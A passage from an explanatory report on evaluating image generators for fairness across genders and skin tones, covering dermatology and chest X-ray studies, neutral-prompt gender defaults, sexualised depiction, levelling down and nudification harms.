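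Only two of the 20 generated images appeared to show darker skin, so the study could not compare accuracy across skin tones. A larger study by Lucie Joerg and colleagues comes closer to making that comparison. According to ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images*, they generated 4,000 images of 20 skin conditions in mid-2024 with prompts that asked for "a person". Two dermatology residents then tried to diagnose the conditions in a random sample of 200 images.

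| Generator | Images showing darker skin | Images with the intended disease |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |

Firefly's images came close to the makeup of the US population, so by proportional representation it was the fairest of the four models. It was also the least useful for teaching, because it almost never drew the right disease.

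ConsultantLive gives accuracy for each generator but not for each skin tone. A tester has to compare skin tones within each generator, because pooling the images would be misleading. If each generator supplied a quarter of the images and was equally accurate on light and dark skin, the intended disease would still appear in about 16% of the pictures of light skin but only 7% of those of dark skin, because most of the dark-skinned patients would come from Firefly.

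Doctors' accuracy is a further complication. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* that skin tone can change how a disease looks and whether doctors recognise it. If doctors recognised a disease in 75% of real photographs of light skin and 60% of those of dark skin, a 15-point gap on generated images might come entirely from the doctors. Testing doctors on real photographs of each group would provide a baseline.

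Experienced doctors can also overlook errors in a convincing picture. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at one generated image of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches, alongside three real photographs. Residents spotted the generated image more often than senior dermatologists did. The experts pointed out its biological inconsistencies only after learning which image was generated. The study used only one generated image, so it is weak evidence about expertise, but it suggests giving raters a list of features to check instead of asking only whether a picture looks right.

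None of this directly tests whether models perform equally well across genders. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* found that the patients' sex in 9,060 generated images did not match the real epidemiology of 29 diseases, but this concerns who appears in the images rather than their quality. A direct test would generate images of each disease in women and men, across several skin tones, and have dermatologists diagnose them without seeing the prompts.

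### How FID can miss an anatomical error

FID compares two sets of images and ignores the prompts, so it can't detect when a realistic image doesn't match its prompt. As a hypothetical example, a generator of chest X-rays might confuse breast tissue with an effusion in women, because both look pale and appear over the lower part of the lungs.

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 X-rays of women and 1,000 of men, and 100 of each should show an effusion. The generator makes no mistakes for men, but for women it leaves the effusion out of 50 of the X-rays that should show one and adds one to 50 that should not.

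| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays showing an effusion | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| X-rays labelled "effusion" that show one | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| All X-rays that match their prompt | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

If the X-rays are otherwise realistic, the women's images as a set look just like those a perfect generator would have produced, so FID would be the same as for a perfect generator and could be equal for women and men. But half of the women's effusion labels are on the wrong images, and a diagnostic model trained on them would probably miss more effusions in real women.

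Ibrahim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether generated X-rays showed five requested diseases, and CompDiff scored best overall. Reporting this check separately for women and men would reveal the misplaced effusions, as long as the classifier doesn't confuse them with breast tissue.

### Equal accuracy of the trained model

The most direct way to find out whether generated images help patients is to train a diagnostic model on them and test it on real scans. A common measure of the model's performance is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen scan with the disease above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

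Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on generated chest X-rays alone and tested them on real ones. The AUC was 0.72 with CompDiff's images, 0.69 with RoentGen-v2's and 0.68 with FairDiffusion's. Models trained on CompDiff's images classed 40% of the diseased X-rays as healthy, compared with 46% for RoentGen-v2's and 44% for FairDiffusion's.

They also trained models first on generated X-rays and then on real ones, using 48 combinations of settings, and tested them on two collections of real X-rays. In 84.4% of the evaluations, switching from RoentGen-v2's images to CompDiff's raised the AUC for the sex that had fared worse with RoentGen-v2's. It did the same for the worst-served race in 87.5% of evaluations and for the worst-served age group in 71.9%. This is good evidence that CompDiff helped the sex that was worse off, but it doesn't show that the gap closed, because the other sex usually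 improved too.

Li and colleagues report that FairGen improved fairness by 80.0% on chest X-rays, 95.9% on skin images and 35.2% on brain scans. The table gives the chest results, which compare women and men. Li and colleagues treat ESSP as a measure of how well the model serves the worst-off group. Higher scores are better for ESSP, and lower scores are better for the other three measures.

| Training images | ESSP | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy range |
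|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 25.62 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion | 39.21 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Real and FairDiffusion | 52.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Real and FairGen | 61.08 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The four measures improved by 138%, 87%, 20% and 75% from the first row to the last. These improvements average 80.0%, which matches the reported gain, so the reported gain doesn't mean that the gap between women and men shrank by 80%. The figures for skin tone and age are averages of the same kind.

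Equal opportunity improved least, though it is arguably the most important measure for patients. It compares how often the model detects a disease in women and men who have it, and FairGen did worse on it than both Stable Diffusion and FairDiffusion. Demographic parity, which for a diagnostic model means giving each diagnosis equally often to women and men, improved much more. But equal diagnosis rates aren't clearly desirable, since some diseases are more common in one sex.

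With Stable Diffusion's images, the model had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. FairGen raised the men's AUC to 0.74 and, according to Li and colleagues, narrowed the gap without lowering the women's AUC.

Other studies suggest that sex gaps in trained models are often smaller than gaps by race or age. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that two models trained on synthetic X-rays had AUC gaps of 0.011 and 0.012 by sex and 0.014 and 0.013 by race. Models trained on real X-rays had race gaps of 0.030 to 0.075. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, models for detecting eye disease in real images had a 3% gap in missed cases between women and men and a 43% gap between two age groups.

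The result also depends on how the developer uses the images. *CIPHER* (2026), a study of chest and skin images, found the best balance of accuracy and fairness with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Ibrahim and colleagues found no consistent advantage from CompDiff's images when they mixed real and synthetic X-rays during training, but the same images helped when they trained on the synthetic X-rays first and real ones afterwards. A developer who changes the training method therefore has to repeat the test.

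### Choosing a test for deployment

When a generator supplies training data, the evidence best supports testing the diagnostic model's accuracy on real patients, separately for women and men. This test measures what matters to patients and would probably detect the misplaced effusions that FID misses. It also fits the AI Act, since a diagnostic model sold as a medical device is more likely than the generator to be the high-risk system. FID remains useful for comparing versions of a generator during development, but it is unsuitable for approving one because its result for women and men can reverse with the choice of features.

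A model can be equally poor for both sexes, so the developer should also set a minimum detection rate for each. They should compare the model with one trained only on real images as well. If the gap between women and men is just as large without the generated images, the generator didn't cause it.

The test images should come from the hospitals that will use the model. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, CompDiff's images raised the average detection rate for a collapsed lung from 67.6% to 70.7% on X-rays from the same collection as the training data. On an outside collection, they raised it from 39.8% to 42.6%. The difference in detection rate between the two collections was about nine times the gain from the better generator.

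Such a test needs many patients. If a model detects about 70% of cases, measuring the difference between women and men to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,800 people of each sex who have the disease. With 100 of each sex, the margin of error is almost 13 points.

Generated images might help test diagnostic models on groups with few real patients. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an existing model this way on Asian women aged 60 to 80. With 51 real X-rays, they estimated its AUC at 0.878. With CompDiff's X-rays, the estimate was 0.777, much closer to the 0.783 from a larger set of 211 real ones. Across the nine rarest groups, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff's images and 0.074 with the small real sample. But the real sample was more accurate for the nine largest groups, and Ibrahim and colleagues still consider real patients necessary for final validation. Using the same generator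 for training and testing would also be a problem, because the test images would contain any generator mistakes the model had learned.

Generated images used for teaching need a different test, which is whether specialists judge them clinically correct for each sex and skin tone. A diagnostic model may still perform well if some of its training images are wrong, as long as it also trains on many real ones. But a lecturer may show students only one picture of psoriasis, and they will learn from it, so it has to show the disease correctly.

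## Harms that equal performance does not detect

A test of performance parity compares how well a model carries out requests that name different genders. It does not cover requests that leave gender unspecified, or details the model adds unprompted. It also counts carrying out a request well as good performance even when the request is harmful, such as one to undress someone in a photograph.

### Who appears when the prompt names no gender

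*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that image generators draw men by default in most everyday scenes. The study used 3,217 neutral prompts covering 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Five open models, two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion, each produced 200 images per prompt. A separate program judged each person's gender from a cropped picture, so that the background could not influence the result. After images with no clear gender and images showing both women and men were discarded, 2,293,295 remained.

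| Subject of the prompts | Images showing women |
|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Baby care | 88% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Job interviews | 41% |
| Making money | 24% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |
| Construction jobs | 1% |

Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones. Occupations gave the most lopsided results, so the many studies that test only occupations have looked at an extreme case.

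Girrbach and colleagues did not test gender-explicit prompts, so the same five models might still satisfy performance parity.

The default also depends on the prompt's wording. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) examined colour portraits generated by DALL-E 3, Midjourney and a version of Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in 73% of the images when the prompt used the word "person", but in only 23% when it used "competent person". For Stable Diffusion, the number of women fell from 56 in 64 images to none. A tester who used only the first prompt would have concluded that the models underrepresent men.

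Improving a fidelity score can make the imbalance worse. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with images of women generated from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", which fit a woman as well as a man. They then adjusted the starting noise to raise each image's score. About 26% of the images changed to show men when they used CLIP's score, and about 39% did when they used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. These figures are approximate because a classifier based on CLIP labelled the genders.

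Newer systems may have the same problem, though the evidence is limited. Scimex's *AI images of doctors may be reinforcing stereotypes* describes a December 2025 test in which six of ChatGPT's 24 portraits of doctors showed women. With so few images, the underlying share of women could be from about 12% to 45%.

Asking for a woman in the prompt helps only users who notice the problem, and someone who types "a competent person" may never think about gender. This limits the advice to do so in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), and it limits the same point when used to defend performance parity.

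A more convincing reply is that a developer can also count the women and men in images generated from neutral prompts. But the developer needs a target for that count, and most everyday activities have no statistics like the workforce figures for occupations. Girrbach and colleagues could therefore show only for occupations that the models exaggerate real differences. For a prompt such as "a person worrying about money", an even split may be the only practical target.

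### Clothing, objects and pose

When a prompt does name a gender, the gender word can change much more of the image than the person. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* used sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. The researchers gave all three prompts the same starting noise and tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.4 to 2.1. A program listed the objects in each image and separated those the prompt named from those the model added.

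The added objects differed significantly between women and men in every collection of prompts. To show the direction, the researchers calculated a score for each object:

BS = C(m) / (C(m) + (N(m)/N(f)) × C(f)),

where C(m) and C(f) are the number of times the object appeared with male and female prompts, and N(m) and N(f) are the numbers of prompts. An object that appears equally often with both scores 0.5. In one collection, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "child" 0.31, "salad" 0.22 and "family" 0.11. A family was therefore about eight times as likely to appear with a woman as with a man.

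Objects named in the prompts mostly showed no significant difference across genders, and the researchers advise users to name the objects they want. This result offers limited reassurance, because a lack of significant difference does not establish equality and the program found few named objects to compare. For prompts about professions, only 15% of the images contained an object that the program could link to its word in the prompt.

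An older study tested named items directly and found large gaps. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, asked three models for a woman or a man in 16 situations, such as riding a bike. In one version the prompt left the clothing open, and in the other it named one of 15 items. Human annotators checked which items appeared. The gap between genders, called the GEP score, is

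GEP = (1/n) × Σⱼ |w(j) − m(j)|,

where w(j) and m(j) are the shares of women's and men's images that show item j, and n is the number of items. Because the formula takes absolute values before averaging, a shortage of ties on women can't cancel out a shortage of dresses on men.

| Model | GEP, clothing left open | GEP, clothing named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
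| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Naming the clothing in the prompt widened the overall gap for all three models. None of them could reliably draw a man in a dress, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion struggled to draw a woman in a tie. CogView2 rarely drew any of the 15 items on anyone, so its low score in the first column is not a sign of fairness.

A fidelity test could catch a model that produces a man in trousers when the prompt is "a man in a dress". The tester only has to include such prompts, which templates about occupations leave out. Bias is harder to detect with open prompts such as "a woman holding an umbrella", because a dress fits the prompt as well as a suit does, and the test would count each image as correct.

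The same is true of pose. Weinmann and colleagues also asked their three generators for 384 portraits of women and 384 of men.

| Feature | Women | Men | Generators with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image filled by the face | 10% | 13% | DALL-E 3, Midjourney |
| Curve of the lips in smiling faces | 16.6° | 14.0° | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion |

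Weinmann and colleagues measured these features because earlier psychological research links prominent faces with perceived competence, and smiles and tilted heads with low dominance. Almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's images, so they couldn't compare smiles between genders for that model. They didn't measure viewers' reactions, so their study doesn't show how much harm a two-degree difference in head tilt does.

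These differences could even improve a generator's FID score. If a tester compares generated women with photographs of women, and those women smile more than the photographed men, the generator scores best by reproducing that pattern.

Many of the differences may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues deliberately write of "differences" instead of "bias", and *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* treats the link between women and dresses as less worrying than a link between women and kitchens. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, because a score for fidelity or quality doesn't show which ones do.

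### Sexualised depiction

A picture can match its prompt and have no visible flaws, yet show a woman partly undressed when the prompt doesn't call for it. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment in which Abdel Magid and colleagues raised images' PickScore, which made the images more sexual, especially those of women. The prompts were innocuous, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". The researchers used a classifier for unsafe content and also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin below the face. This share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

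Models may also do this without any such adjustment. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. The prompts asked for a front photo of a person, and most also named a trait such as "intelligent" or "unhappy". In both versions, women had bare shoulders or visible cleavage more often than men, whatever the trait, and a detector flagged more images of women as unsafe.

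Doh and colleagues warn that such detectors tend to flag women too readily, so part of the gap may come from the detector. Measuring bare skin avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a judgement about what is suggestive, but it doesn't account for whether the clothing suits the person's role, such as swimmer or lawyer.

Not every study finds that women fare worse. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, images of women generated from prompts without positive or negative words received significantly lower ratings for unsafe content than images of the other groups. Negative words raised the ratings for every gender. The two studies used different prompts and rating methods, so a developer can't assume that either result applies to another model.

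Averages for women can also hide large differences between groups of women. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion, used a classifier that scores how "sexy" an image is from 0 to 1. The average was 0.26 for prompts about women, but 0.11 for "woman from the UK" and 0.63 for similar prompts about Latin American women. For three prompts that asked for ordinary pictures, the model's safety filter replaced 17 of 150 images (about 11%) with black ones. A performance test would record these failures if it counted refusals.

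These harms can also affect men. *Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues) examined pictures of romantic couples from Fluxmania V, a version of Flux shared on CivitAI. About 54% of the gay men were partly or fully nude, compared with 15% of the heterosexual men. Comparing all women with all men would not detect this difference, because it is between two groups of men.

A defender of performance parity can make the test detect much of this harm by counting unrequested nudity as a failure of fidelity to the prompt. "A woman holding a cellphone" implies a clothed woman, and a question-answering check could cover whether the person is dressed for the setting. The test would have to exclude prompts for sexual content, which are common. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the share of images on CivitAI that the site classed as unsafe for work rose from 41%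 in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024.

A model that produced unrequested nudity as often for men as for women would pass a test of equal performance. The test therefore also needs an upper limit on unrequested nudity for each gender.

### Non-binary and transgender people

A test that compares only women with men can't show how a model draws transgender people or people of other genders. Early evidence suggested that models drew them badly. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that adding the word "transgender" to a prompt often made Stable Diffusion produce partial nudity. In the examples from DALL-E 2, all the transgender women were white and had features usually seen as masculine, such as facial hair. One model drew two people when the prompt included "Two-spirit", a gender identity in some Indigenous North American cultures.

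Vonderhaar and colleagues measured a similar problem in a newer model. They generated 160 images for each prompt and sorted the couples by appearance.

| Couple requested | Images that matched | Images of heterosexual couples |
|---|---|---|
| Gay | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Lesbian | 74.4% | 24.4% |
| Two male-presenting people | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| Same-sex | 13.8% | 82.5% |
| Non-binary | 3.8% | 85.6% |

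Fluxmania V is a community version of Flux, so the original may do better. Even so, the results show that the user's choice of words matters a lot. Prompts with "same-sex" failed most of the time and mostly produced pornographic images of heterosexual couples.

Adding more groups to the test is the obvious remedy, and it works well for output quality because raters can judge whether a person looks human, has malformed hands or is needlessly nude without deciding the person's gender. They can then compare the results for "a non-binary surgeon" with those for "a female surgeon" and "a male surgeon".

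Fidelity is a harder problem because non-binary people have no common appearance. When Fluxmania V drew someone who looked non-binary to the researchers, about 98% of the time it was a masculine-looking person in feminine clothing. A developer could lower the model's mismatch rate by making it produce this stereotype every time. Automatic detectors don't solve the problem, because Girrbach and colleagues found that current models for describing images rarely apply the label "non-binary".

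The people depicted are better judges of these harms. *Stereotypes and Smut* surveyed 35 non-cisgender people about the generated images and possible remedies, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Such a survey can't give a precise error rate, but it can show whether people in the group would recognise themselves in a picture that passes the test, or object to it.

### Equality by making one group worse off

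If a model fails on 10% of requests for women and 2% of requests for men, a developer can close the gap by improving the images of women or by making the images of men worse until both rates are 10%. Either change satisfies performance parity.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call the second method levelling down. They argue that many methods for making AI systems fairer work at least partly in this way, and that researchers rarely measure who loses or explain why the loss is justified. The philosophical objection is that levelling down makes one group worse off without helping the other, since women who use the model get the same pictures as before.

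An image generator can perform equally across genders and still be useless. When Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024, requests for women and requests for men failed equally often because all of them failed. Google was not trying to achieve parity, but a test that measured only the gap between genders would have given Gemini a perfect score.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose a minimum standard of performance for every group, so that developers have to raise the worst results. The table applies a 5% limit on each error rate and a tolerance band of 2 percentage points to four versions of a hypothetical model.

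| Version | Errors, women | Errors, men | Gap within 2 points? | Both rates within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 2% | No | No |
| Levelled down | 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
| Women's images improved | 4% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Both improved | 4% | 0.5% | No | Yes |

The minimum standard rules out the levelled-down version, which is a strong reply to the objection, but it doesn't completely remove the conflict. The last version draws women as well as the third does, and draws men better. It still fails because its gap is 3.5 points, and a developer could make it pass by making it worse at drawing men.

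A strict egalitarian might accept that result, because offering a service that works visibly better for men shows less concern for women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell take such arguments seriously but think that anyone who relies on them must show that the gain in equality is worth the loss. That seems hard to show for pictures of surgeons. It would be more sensible to respond to the gap in the last version by continuing to improve the images of women than by making the images of men worse.

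### Capabilities that harm the person depicted

Performance parity assumes that a group benefits when a model draws it well, but convincing fake nude images harm the people they depict. A "nudification" tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude image, usually without that person's knowledge. If the tool worked on women but not on men, its developer could achieve performance parity by making it work equally well on men.

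General image models have shown a gap of this kind. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), a safety study of Stable Diffusion models, found that 54% of the nude images of men left out the genitals, usually by stopping at the waist, while 18% of the nude images of women covered or omitted them. The models also sometimes gave men female anatomy. The study suggests that the training data contained more female than male nudity. By the usual standards of fidelity, the models performed better on requests for women, and a tester would record the poor images of men as a fault. Correcting it would create a new way to harm men without reducing the harm to women.

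Equal performance would not make the harm equal, because the people who misuse these tools mostly choose women. *The State of Deepfakes* (Deeptrace, 2019) reported that all the victims on the deepfake pornography sites it examined were women, though it mostly covered face-swapped videos and predates today's generators. If users uploaded 950 photographs of women and 50 of men to a tool that worked 80% of the time for both, it would produce fake nudes of 760 women and 40 men.

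Performance parity applies only to legitimate uses, so a tester should leave harmful requests out. The tester must first decide which uses are legitimate, and that decision depends on consent and harm rather than on the model's performance.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* added a ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider can't escape it by showing that its app treats women and men alike.

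Comparing genders remains useful for testing safeguards. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of requests to undress women and 0.1% of requests to undress men. The gap of 0.9 percentage points would pass a test that allows a gap of 2 points, even though requests to undress women succeed ten times as often. Making the filter equally bad for men would be absurd, so the tester should set a very low limit for both genders and report each rate. Removing the model's ability to undress anyone is a form of levelling down, but it takes away nothing that anyone had a right to.

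### Which harms a better test could catch

A better performance test can detect a harm if the individual picture falls short of what its prompt reasonably implies, or if the test sets a minimum standard for each group. The other harms need a different measure, either because each picture is acceptable by itself or because the model should not make the picture at all. For two of the six harms, a better performance test can detect only part of the harm, and the rest needs a different measure.

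| Harm | Could a better performance test catch it? | What to measure or require |
|---|---|---|
| Only men under neutral prompts | No | The share of each gender, compared with a stated target |
| Different clothing, objects and poses | Only when the prompt names them | Success with named items; for the rest, how often each feature appears with each gender |
| Sexualised depiction | Yes | Unrequested nudity as a failure, with an upper limit for each group |
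| Poor depiction of non-binary and transgender people | Partly | Quality and nudity for more groups; for stereotypes, the judgement of the people depicted |
| Levelling down | Yes | A maximum error rate for each group |
| Nudification | No | A ban, and safeguards that block nearly all requests for every group |
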